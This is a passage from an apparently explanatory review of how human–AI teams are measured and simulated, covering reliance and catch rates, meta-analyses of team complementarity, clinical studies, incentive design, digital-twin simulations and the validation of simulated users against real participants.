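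*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. It compares the real person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but knows, in each case, how likely the AI and the person are to be right. If the ideal decision-maker scores below the best possible score, the difference is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the ideal decision-maker's score and the real person's is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Developers need to know which loss is larger, because telling people to trust the AI more can only reduce the first.

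**Trust.** Trust questionnaires are easy to add to a study, but a high score may accompany good or bad decisions. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants rated how they related to the AI, including how much they trusted it. Higher ratings correlated weakly with both higher accuracy (0.26) and more overreliance (0.22), so a designer who raised this rating would not know whether accuracy or overreliance had increased.

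Teaching people to judge their own performance more accurately may not help them when the AI is wrong. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In one study, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their performance to judge it more accurately, but it did not detectably improve their final answers when the AI was wrong.

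### When the AI is wrong

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. On the cases that the AI got wrong in an art-judgment task that Liu reanalysed, participants were right 51% of the time before they saw its advice and 34% afterwards. Dermatology professionals with an average of 15.5 years of experience fell from 51% to 44% on a different task. The second figure in each pair is the catch rate, which measures how well people do after seeing the wrong advice. A tester also needs the first figure to see how much the advice lowered their accuracy.

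The first figure, taken before people see any advice, also shows how hard the cases were. In a trip-planning study, catch rates ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. People's first answers varied in much the same way, so most of the difference existed before they saw any advice. Someone who saw only the final answers might wrongly conclude that complicated trips make people gullible.

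Raising the catch rate helps little if people do it by distrusting everything. In the art study, participants with higher catch rates tended to do worse on the cases the AI got right. Liu therefore recommends reporting performance on both right and wrong advice.

Both rates can also change during use. One group of chess players received advice whose accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after the first 20 of 30 trials. Their share of good moves fell from 70% in the ten trials before the change to 21% in the five after it, then recovered to 33% in the last five as they started to adapt. A rate measured in the first 20 trials would have been badly wrong for the last ten.

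### How teams have done in experiments

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported all three scores. They registered their plan in advance and extracted 370 comparisons. To put results from different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples.

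On average, teams did better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than the better of the two members (g = −0.23). Most of the work involved decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Measured against the better member, teams averaged −0.27 in these tasks and +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The gain in creation tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

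In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The researchers suggest that creation tasks offer a more natural division of labour, in which the person supplies an idea and the AI fills in routine detail.

Team performance also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams beat both members when people were better (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The break-even ratio suggests that a simpler reason may also contribute. A more accurate AI leaves the person fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake.

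Few of these experiments used generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since covered that gap with a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. By October 2026 it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, teams beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better member, by 0.35.

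The second result is less secure than the first, because it comes from 171 comparisons in only 54 experiments. The other experiments did not score the AI alone, so it is unknown whether their teams beat it. When the researchers removed eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. The gain over people alone is also uncertain because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

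Teams that divided the work did better on both comparisons in the newer data. This analysis was exploratory, so the difference might reflect other features of those experiments. The automated method could also have introduced errors. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after full-text review and found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers, but the researchers' own checks were small.

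In both analyses, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The averages are therefore good reason to doubt an untested claim that a team beats its members, but they don't reliably predict how a particular team will do.

### When can a team beat both its members?

Two papers from 2026 approach this question mathematically. Campagner and colleagues assume only that the task is a yes-or-no question with a known answer. They first consider teams that keep any answer the person and the AI agree on. Such a team beats the AI if and only if the person resists wrong advice more often than they reject a correction. It beats the person if and only if the AI corrects the person more often than it misleads them. In the knee-scan team, the AI corrected the radiologists in 46 cases and misled them in 21, so the team beat the radiologists.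 But the radiologists resisted wrong advice in 202 cases and rejected a correction in 238, so the team lost to the AI.

The paper also gives a general version, which allows for people who abandon a shared answer. Its condition for beating the AI is the break-even ratio expressed in numbers of cases. The general version holds for any team that answers yes-or-no questions, however its members think and however similar their errors are. But because it counts outcomes, it can't predict a team's success before the data are collected.

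Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical studies published between 2022 and 2025. The table adds the catch and false-override rates calculated from their counts.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | c | f | c/f | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
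| Intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

The last three teams beat both their members, and in all three the people alone were better than the AI. The four failures happened mainly because people ignored good advice. In all four, people rejected a correction from the AI at least five times as often as the AI misled them. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit this explanation well. The radiologists reading knee scans, for example, caught a larger share of the AI's errors than the successful colorectal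 team did.

The ulcerative colitis study shows that a team can achieve complementarity without relying appropriately on the AI. The doctors rejected 345 of the AI's corrections and accepted only 174, but they resisted its wrong advice often enough to make up for this.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to predict a team's success from how much its members' errors overlap and how well the members' confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones.

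Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases and they disagree in 32%. A team that always chose the right answer when they disagreed would score 96%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of cases and they disagree in only 16%, so the team could score at most 88% by choosing between their answers. In either case, a team that settles disagreements by tossing a coin scores 80%, the same as each member alone. To do better, the team has to choose the right answer in more than half of the disagreements, and confidence is one possible clue to which answer is right.

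Guo and colleagues conclude that above a certain error correlation, no rule for combining the two members' answers and confidence levels can beat the better member. They reason that members with very similar errors disagree mostly on cases in which both are unsure, so their confidence gives little guidance. They tested this on image-classification data with 4,000 person–model pairs. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 points over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

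This impossibility result assumes that each member receives evidence with normally distributed noise and is more confident when the evidence is stronger. The simple formula for the threshold is accurate only when both members are barely better than chance. The paper is inconsistent about more accurate members. Under the formula, their errors can be more correlated, but according to the accompanying explanation, the errors of nearly perfect members must be almost uncorrelated. A developer should therefore estimate the threshold from trial data.

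The result also doesn't cover discussions in which the members come up with a new answer together, and Guo and colleagues warn that it may fail for language models that are confident even when wrong. In practice, the result is useful as an early warning. If doctors and an AI do poorly on the same scans in a trial, a better display of the AI's confidence is unlikely to help much.

### Is accuracy too narrow a target?

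A team can achieve complementarity, meaning that it outperforms both its members, and still be slow, unfair or not good enough to use. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that two very poor performers achieve complementarity if they do slightly better together. An overall gain can also hide losses for a particular group of patients. Because researchers can only calculate complementarity once they know the right answers, a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the next patient.

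They propose treating complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside others such as its training, monitoring and record on different groups. They advise regulators not to require it by law, because developers would then aim to narrowly outperform the better member and neglect everything else.

To account for time and effort, they subtract a cost from the gain:

Net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost

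Here λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement that an institution would accept for each unit of cost. The earlier team, which scored 91.5% with an AI that scores 90% alone, gets 15 more answers right per 1,000 cases than the AI does. If the person spends two minutes on each case, that is 2,000 minutes of work, or more than two hours for each extra right answer. A hospital might accept this for cancer diagnoses, while a company sorting customer emails probably would not. The choice of λ is a value judgment, so two institutions can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same trial. Ferrario and colleagues ask institutions to publish and justify the λ they use.

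The severity of errors can also affect whether it is worth keeping a person on the team. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that it may be, even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided the person prevents rare errors that would be very costly. They suggest weighting each kind of error by its expected cost. In the break-even calculation, if each AI error the person catches would have cost K times as much as each error the person introduces, the required ratio falls to a/(1 − a) divided by K. For a 99% accurate AI and K = 20, it falls from 99 to about 5. The lower ratio applies only if the person catches the costly errors, so a study has to record which errors people catch as well as how many.

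Responsibility is harder to put into a formula. An institution may want a named person to answer for each decision even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate. It can still measure how much accuracy it is giving up by comparing the team with the AI alone.

### Pay and the order of answering

Measured rates also depend on whether participants have a reason to check the AI. Suppose a study pays five cents for each right answer, and participants can either accept every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time or check its answers with c = 0.60 and f = 0.05. Checking would earn them only 7.5 cents more per 100 tasks, so a sensible participant might not bother. The study would then record a low catch rate, which would be little evidence of how often a doctor would catch errors when a patient could die.

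*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of decision-making by paid online workers, published up to November 2023. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, eight gave no information about pay, and 12 discussed how incentives might have affected their results. Some bonuses depended on passing a fixed mark, such as 65% accuracy. If the AI alone exceeds that mark, participants can earn the bonus without checking its answers.

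The few studies in the review that varied the rewards had mixed results. One found an effect on overreliance, while another found that higher stakes did not change people's trust in a model, at least over the small range it tested. Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which behaviour they want to encourage before choosing how to pay for it, and publish their reasons. Raees and Papangelis also report that people rely on wrong advice less when a right answer is worth much more to them than the effort of finding it.

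If people answer before they see the AI's advice, researchers can tell whether the advice changed their minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) extends this design by revealing the AI's prediction and its explanation in separate steps, which isolates the effect of each. But in everyday use the advice often comes first, so asking people to answer before seeing it can be less realistic. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) showed the advice first because that order is common in practice, especially when people label data with an AI's help. The most common type of team in Hughes and Habli's survey also used that order.

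Asking for a first answer can change behaviour, since it makes people think about the case before the AI can influence them. Campagner and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard for this reason, and all seven of their clinical studies used it. The catch rates in those studies may therefore be higher than in a clinic where doctors see the AI's verdict as soon as they open the scan. A tester can measure c and f in that clinic without asking for a first answer, because calculating them requires only the AI's advice, the final answer and the correct answer. To find out how the advice affects the doctors, the tester would also need a separate group of doctors to read the same scans without the advice.

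## How is a human–AI team simulated?

Trials like these need a finished AI and enough people to use it. Developers who have neither can simulate the team instead. Unlike a model checker, a simulation follows one possible course of events at a time, usually through a more detailed model. Developers run the simulation hundreds or thousands of times with different settings and random events.

In *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams*, Langley and MacLellan compare three ways to predict how well a team will work. Building the AI and testing it with people is slow and expensive. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a person secretly plays the AI, so researchers don't have to build it, but they still have to run an experiment. Simulating both the human and the AI requires neither a working AI nor an experiment with people, so developers can discard poor designs early.

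### Five ways to represent the person

| The person is | Inputs | Outputs | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a set of rules or equations | times, success rates, the chance of accepting advice | speed, accuracy, bottlenecks | low | conversation, reasons, any behaviour without a rule |
| a cognitive architecture | task knowledge, the display, the timing of events | each glance, memory and action, with its timing | slow to write and debug, cheap to run | most emotion and social pressure |
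| a policy learned from human play | recordings of people doing the task | an action for each situation | recording and training, then cheap to run | behaviour that is not in the recordings |
| a language-model twin | a written profile, memories, a description of the scene | actions, messages, survey answers | quick to set up, with a charge for each model call | bodily states, real emotion and perception |
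| a real person in a simulated environment | participants, training, a virtual or staged setting | real actions, speech and opinions | high for every run | real danger, months of use, most rare events |

Langley and MacLellan use a rule-based simulation that represents the task as a network of steps. Each link has a time and a chance of success, and a token for each team member moves through the network. One of their models covers Dice Adventure, a game in which three players each search for an orb and can advance only when all three have found theirs. If each player has a 50% chance of finding their orb on every turn, each needs two turns on average, but the team needs 3.1 because it waits for the slowest player. Replacing one player with an AI that always succeeds on its first turn only reduces the team's average to 2.7.

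Another simulation modelled Space Transit, a game in which players connect stations to train lines and lose if too many passengers are left waiting. It predicted that play would last twice as long if an AI connected stations while the person improved the lines. This prediction is based on assumed rates, such as how many passengers a train delivers, rather than on results from real players.

ACT-R, the cognitive architecture behind the simulated driver described earlier, has separate parts for seeing, remembering and moving, each with limits on its speed. After an analyst adds knowledge of a particular task, a run might show that an operator who was reading a map when a warning appeared pressed the button two seconds too late. Unlike a rule with a single success rate, the run would also show which step used up the time.

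Researchers often use the cooking game Overcooked to study policies learned from human play. Two cooks fetch ingredients, cook them and deliver the dishes in a cramped kitchen, and they lose time whenever they block each other. Researchers record pairs of people playing and train a network to predict what a person would do next. The network can then take the person's place as a "human proxy". Without a proxy, developers often train an AI with copies of itself. The copies can settle into habits that suit each other, such as always using the same counter to pass plates, and the AI may then do badly with a person who doesn't share them.

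A proxy may get stuck where a person would not, because one odd move can lead to a situation that no recorded player reached. Developers also need separate recordings to build one proxy for training and another for testing. If they use the same proxy for both, a good score may only mean that the AI has adapted to that proxy.

Real people in a simulated environment can behave in ways its designers didn't anticipate. In the HAC-ER disaster game, players ignored instructions because of tiredness and friendship. Simulated responders would have done the same only if their designers had thought to include those factors.

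### A model of when people accept advice

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, describe a person who receives advice with two quantities: self-confidence and trust. They call this the confidence-gated probabilistic reliance model. For each case, the person has an answer of their own and a level of confidence in it, C. A threshold, τ (tau), separates cases in which the person feels sure from cases in which they don't. The final answer is:

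- the person's own answer, if C is above τ
- the AI's answer with probability r, and otherwise the person's own, if C is at or below τ

The probability r represents trust, and it depends on how often the AI contradicts the person when they feel sure:

r = 1 − d

Here d is the share of the confident cases in which the AI and the person disagree. The researchers chose this rule because earlier experiments suggested that such disagreements affect trust especially strongly. In an older version of the model, an unsure person always accepted the AI's answer.

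Let p be the share of cases in which the person is confident, h₁ the person's error rate in those cases, h₂ the person's error rate in the other cases, and m the AI's error rate in those other cases. Then:

Team error = p × h₁ + (1 − p) × [r × m + (1 − r) × h₂]

The AI's accuracy in the cases where the person is confident affects the result only through r. Suppose a person is confident in 600 of 1,000 cases, and is right in 540 of those and in half of the other 400. Two AIs are both right in 80% of the 400. In the 600 confident cases, one AI always gives the same answer as the person, including the mistakes, while the other is always right.

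The AI that copies the person never disagrees in the confident cases, so r is 1 and the team gets 540 + 320 = 860 cases right. The more accurate AI disagrees in the 60 confident cases that the person gets wrong, so r falls to 0.9 and the team gets 540 + 400 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 848 right. The more accurate AI produces the worse team, even though it would score 92% alone and the other AI would score 86%.

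This happens because a confident person in the model never changes an answer. If real people accepted more than one in five of the second AI's 60 corrections, its team would do better than the first AI's team. A developer should measure how often people accept corrections before choosing an AI that agrees with their mistakes.

Amin and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of AI models, a single AI generally cannot be optimal at both agreeing with people where they are confident and being right where they are unsure. They propose training a separate AI for each and showing the advice of whichever is more confident. They tested this with simulated people on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. Working alone, the simulated person was right 65.1% of the time.

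| AI design | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| AI trained to agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| AI trained to be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single AI trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialists, with the more confident one giving the advice | 82.6% | 75.1% |

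The AI trained to agree made the team worse than the person alone, because it earned trust and then gave poor advice on the hard cases. The best team used the pair of specialists but still scored 7.5 points below the pair of AIs working alone, so by the usual definition it did not achieve complementarity.

The simulated people were based partly on real data. In a pilot study, people gave 4,644 labels to 500 images, and the researchers used their agreement as a measure of confidence. A neural network then estimated confidence for the remaining images. But the researchers assumed the rule for r and drew each threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8. They also stopped training the AIs early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for the person to contribute. The comparison favours designs made for people who follow this rule, since every simulated person followed it. The test did not show that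 real people would do better with the two specialists.

### Digital twins in search and rescue

Unlike an equation for accepting advice, a language model can hold a conversation. In January 2024, the US military's research agency, DARPA, invited researchers to use language models to simulate whole teams. DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT)* (2024) offered up to $600,000 for a nine-month feasibility study and up to $400,000 for a nine-month proof of concept. According to the programme's web page, DARPA's *EMHAT*, researchers would create varied digital twins of human team members and have them work with AI systems on tasks that resemble military operations. They would measure how many tasks the teams completed compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapted to what the simulated people did.

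*Compound AI for Decision Advantage* (Volkova, Cassani and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group in the programme gives a twin its traits. Software draws a score for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It keeps the correlations that psychologists have found between these traits, so a very agreeable twin tends to be less neurotic. It then adds details such as age, profession and education, and the language model GPT-4o turns all this into a written profile. The twin also has a memory of facts, skills and past events. At each decision, software retrieves the relevant memories and adds them to the model's instructions.

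The programme's researchers also helped to build VirT-Lab, which lets people set up a team simulation by describing it in ordinary language. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used it to recreate a rescue mission that real teams of three had played in the video game Minecraft with advice from AI agents. The team has to find 35 victims in a building and bring them to a hospital room within 2,000 time steps. An engineer clears blocked paths, a medic stabilises critical victims, and a transporter carries victims to the hospital. Nobody knows at the start where the victims are, and each member can carry only one victim at a time.

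At every step, VirT-Lab sends each twin its location, the state of its surroundings and the results of its last action. The twin can act, start a conversation or wait. A language model checks whether the proposed action is possible, and if it is not, the twin has to choose again. The system then updates the map and logs what happened and the twin's stated reason. After the mission, each twin fills in a survey about the team, much like the one the human players received.

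The programme's largest reported set of runs used two twins and one AI agent. FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025), a progress report from a laboratory at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, describes about 700 simulated missions in which teams searched for and rescued victims. The researchers examined how the AI's reliability and the twins' readiness to trust affected communication, cohesion, leadership, trust and mission success. They report that both factors were critical. A reliable AI made communication more efficient, reduced cognitive load and helped leaders emerge, while trusting twins adapted and cooperated better.

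These findings are about simulated people. The progress report gives no effect sizes, so a designer can't tell from it whether a more reliable AI saved one more victim or ten. The results may also partly reflect the instructions, because language models learn from text that contains many ideas about trust, and a twin with a trusting profile may be acting out its description. "Cognitive load" is especially hard to interpret because a language model does not tire or lose concentration as a person does.

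Later work with 64 simulated missions has a similar problem. Volkova and colleagues varied how skilled the twins were and how strongly they put the team first. They concluded that engineers should be chosen for skill, medics for team spirit and transporters for both. But their description of an unskilled twin with little team spirit already includes poor execution and ineffective communication. If a twin's profile contains the result, the simulation can't provide independent evidence for it.

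The team's performance also depends on the software around the twins. When Almutairi and colleagues removed the twins' memories in an easy version of the task, the team still rescued everyone but took 1,062 steps instead of 731. Without directions from the system, it rescued only 14 of the 35 victims. Preventing the twins from communicating made almost no difference, with the team finishing in 718 steps. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the search. Mission success in this version is therefore little evidence of the value of communication, however realistic the conversations sound.

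Twins may be unable to simulate some human reactions. Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, argue that twins can imitate patterns of behaviour but not the emotions, bodily processes and perceptions that cause them. They therefore advise against using twins to study, for example, how people react to a robot's appearance. They consider twins better suited to studying how an AI's competence, or its tendency to give reasons, changes trust over time.

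In the first simulated team chats, all five of the 2024 language models tested were more positive than the real players. The twins also tended towards polite, socially acceptable behaviour, and the safety measures in commercial models made hostile or disruptive team members hard to simulate. VirT-Lab ran on one of the five, GPT-4o-mini. Much more capable models have appeared since, but they also need checking for excessive politeness, because a simulation without difficult people will miss the failures that such people cause.

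### Building a simulation step by step

Developers begin by defining the roles, what each member can see and what counts as success. On the night shift of the food-delivery team described earlier, software labels 400 images, a volunteer checks the labels in order, and the planner uses the labels the volunteer confirms. The developers want as few wrong labels as possible to reach the planner.

Evaluators then choose a human model that suits their decision. A rule with one catch rate for a fresh volunteer and another for a tired one is enough to compare staffing plans. Testing whether a warning might disappear before anyone could read it requires a cognitive architecture. Digital twins are more useful for studying what team members say to each other, and a learned policy suits fast shared action if recordings exist to train it on.

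The numbers in the model should come from data. Suppose past records show that the software mislabels 5% of images, and a small trial shows that volunteers catch 80% of the errors in the first 200 images and 50% after that. Of the 20 wrong labels on an average night, ten come in each half. The volunteer misses two of the first ten and five of the second ten, so seven reach the planner. The developers should set aside some of the trial data and check that the simulation reproduces it.

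Next, they vary the design and the assumptions. They could show the volunteer the software's least certain labels first. Suppose this moves 16 of the 20 errors into the first half of the shift. They could also add a second volunteer, so that each checks only 200 images.

| Design | Wrong labels reaching the planner, using the trial's catch rates | If tired volunteers catch 75% | If volunteers in a pair catch only 70% |
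|---|---|---|---|
| One volunteer, original order | 7 | 4.5 | 7 |
| One volunteer, least certain labels first | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Two volunteers, 200 images each | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the trial underestimated how well tired volunteers perform, adding a second volunteer prevents half an error per night instead of the predicted three, but it is still the best design. A simulation can therefore rank designs correctly even when its predicted benefits are wrong. But the ranking changes if volunteers check less carefully because they know that someone else is also checking. The developers could discover this risk by varying the catch rate in the simulation, but only a trial with pairs of volunteers could show whether volunteers actually become less careful.

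These averages can be calculated by hand. A simulation is needed when images arrive in bursts, volunteers take breaks, and drones wait for labels while the radio link fails at random.

Finding rare failures takes a deliberate search. Suppose the planner has the fault described earlier, in which it reloads unconfirmed labels after the radio link drops. The link drops in one shift out of 200, and in 2% of those shifts an unconfirmed label reaches the planner. The failure therefore occurs once in 10,000 shifts on average, so 1,000 ordinary runs have only about a 10% chance of including it. If none of the 1,000 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

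The developers can instead make the link drop in every run. About 20 of the 1,000 runs will then fail. Multiplying that 2% by the one-in-200 chance of a dropped link gives the true rate of one in 10,000. They can also force human failures, for example by making the volunteer confirm everything. Volkova and colleagues propose using twins to study team members who have hidden hostile aims or who break down under stress, since staging such events with real people could be dangerous.

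When a run fails, engineers can replay the same events on the real planner. If the planner accepts the unconfirmed label, the fault is real, even if the simulated volunteer was crude. The estimate of how often the fault occurs is less reliable because it depends on the assumed rates.

To answer an approver's what-if question, developers change one setting and repeat the runs with the same random events, so that any difference comes from the change. This is harder with language-model twins, which can respond differently to identical instructions, so each setting needs many runs. Almutairi and colleagues ran each team size and map only three times, which is too few to compare similar designs reliably.

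A simulation will also produce predictions for conditions that its data do not cover. If the number of images triples to 1,200, the volunteer model predicts that 27 wrong labels will reach the planner. But the trial stopped at 400 images, and a real volunteer might give up long before reaching 1,200. The developers can use this result as a reason to test longer shifts, but not as a forecast.

The relative importance of different factors can change when real people replace simulated users. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the simulated users' personalities and the AI's design had comparable influence in 2,000 simulated negotiations and other conversations, but that the AI's design mattered much more with 290 real participants.

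## Do simulated people predict how real people work with AI?

To find out how far they can trust a simulation, researchers run the same task with simulated and real people and compare the results. Developers and approvers may need a simulation to be right about any of four things:

- the average level, such as how often the team succeeds
- the ranking of conditions, such as which of three designs works best
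- the size of the differences between conditions
- the kinds of failure, meaning who makes which mistakes and why

A simulation can get some of these right and others wrong. Suppose volunteers in the food-delivery team try three designs of the label-checking screen, and three simulations predict their catch rates. All the figures are invented.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
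| Real volunteers | 40% | 50% | 55% | |
| Optimistic simulation | 70% | 80% | 85% | right ranking and differences, level 30 points too high |
| Flat simulation | 46% | 48% | 51% | right ranking and average, differences too small |
| Scrambled simulation | 50% | 55% | 40% | right average, wrong ranking |

The optimistic simulation is good enough for choosing a design, but it would be dangerous to use it as evidence that the team meets a specification requiring an 80% catch rate. The flat simulation also favours design C, but it shows a gain of only five points over design A, so a manager might decide that switching isn't worthwhile. The scrambled simulation gets the average exactly right but would lead developers to reject the best design. Even a simulation with perfect figures could mislead developers about what to fix if real volunteers miss errors because they are tired and simulated ones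 miss them because they misread the map.

### Simulated patients in a medical-advice trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had decided the right answers in advance. Three randomly assigned groups each used one chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

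| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with AI | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | more often than people with AI | about as often as people with AI |
| Simulated patients with AI | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. When a chatbot received the whole description, it almost always named a relevant condition, but it did so in only 66% to 73% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants did little better than chance at picking the correct ones.

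Bean and colleagues added the simulated patients later, outside the preregistered plan, to help explain the human results. GPT-4o played each patient, given the same description and told to act as someone without medical knowledge. It had ten conversations with each chatbot about each of the ten situations, or 300 in all.

These simulated patients did much better than the real participants. They also varied far too little, behaving more like one patient repeating a visit than like ten different patients. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and situation, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Even if 90% of people would choose correctly in some situation, a random group of ten would all do so only about 35% of the time.

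To check whether the simulation at least identified the harder situations, the researchers fitted a straight line relating real scores to simulated ones. With a perfect simulation, real scores would rise by one point for every one-point rise in simulated scores. For the course of action, they rose by 0.33 points with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship.

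If simulated scores jump between 0% and 100% while real scores vary less, the slope will be shallow even when the ranking is right, so a shallow slope does not imply a weak correlation. The simulation may therefore have had some ability to rank situations by how often people chose the right action, but there is no sign that it could do so for naming conditions. With only ten situations per chatbot, all six estimates are imprecise.

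The chatbots and the simulated patients all date from 2024. Newer models know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help real users or only widen the gap between the AI's scores and the users'. Testing newer models without users can't settle this, and the models' scores also depend on the answer format. For example, in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma case in all 25 free-text answers, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option.

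### Training a simulator on real conversations

Developers can try to make simulated people more realistic by training them on records of real ones. To collect such records for *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited online workers to answer multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and paid them a fixed fee plus ten cents for each right answer. Each worker answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some had to give their own answer before opening the chat, while others could go straight to it. Workers had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could word it however they liked. The study collected 7,336 conversations about 396 questions. The researchers also put every question to each chatbot 50 times without a person.

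In only 34% of conversations, the worker typed something close to the original question, received an answer and submitted it. The rest differed in some way from how developers normally test an AI. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points when the models were tested alone, but by only nine points among people who went straight to the chat and five among those who first answered the question themselves.

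The researchers also examined conversations in which people got a question wrong even though GPT-4o always answered it correctly alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had asked a different question or left out a number. A simulation that only models whether people accept good advice would miss most of these failures.

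To build their simulated user, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question and asked it to write the first message to the chatbot. At each later step, the model received the conversation so far and either wrote another message or submitted an answer. They then trained it further on real conversations about 237 of the questions, using each message a person sent and each final answer as a separate training example. The simulated user then held ten new conversations with each chatbot about each of the remaining 159 questions. They compared its accuracy on each question with that of real people.

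| Basis for predicting people's accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's score alone | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Before training, the simulated user greatly overestimated people's accuracy because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. After training, its estimate was closer, and it better predicted which questions people would find hard.

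But simulated users should be compared with the chatbot's own score, which requires no simulated person. The untrained simulated user had a lower correlation than that score for both chatbots. The trained one did better, but for Llama the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 on 124 questions, which could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues also tried a simple formula that combined people's scores alone with the chatbots' scores alone. Its correlation was 0.55 for people who answered first and 0.63 for those who went straight to the chat. These figures come from a larger set of questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a simpler method can provide much of what a trained simulator predicts.

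The trained simulator was tested on new questions, but the chatbots, subjects and source of workers were the same as in its training data, which made the test easier. A developer can't assume the same accuracy when predicting how people will use a new AI for a new task.

### Calibration error and differences between users

An average can look right because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used a measure that prevents this cancellation. They studied τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests, such as exchanging a skateboard, while a language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in the right state and gives the customer all the required information.

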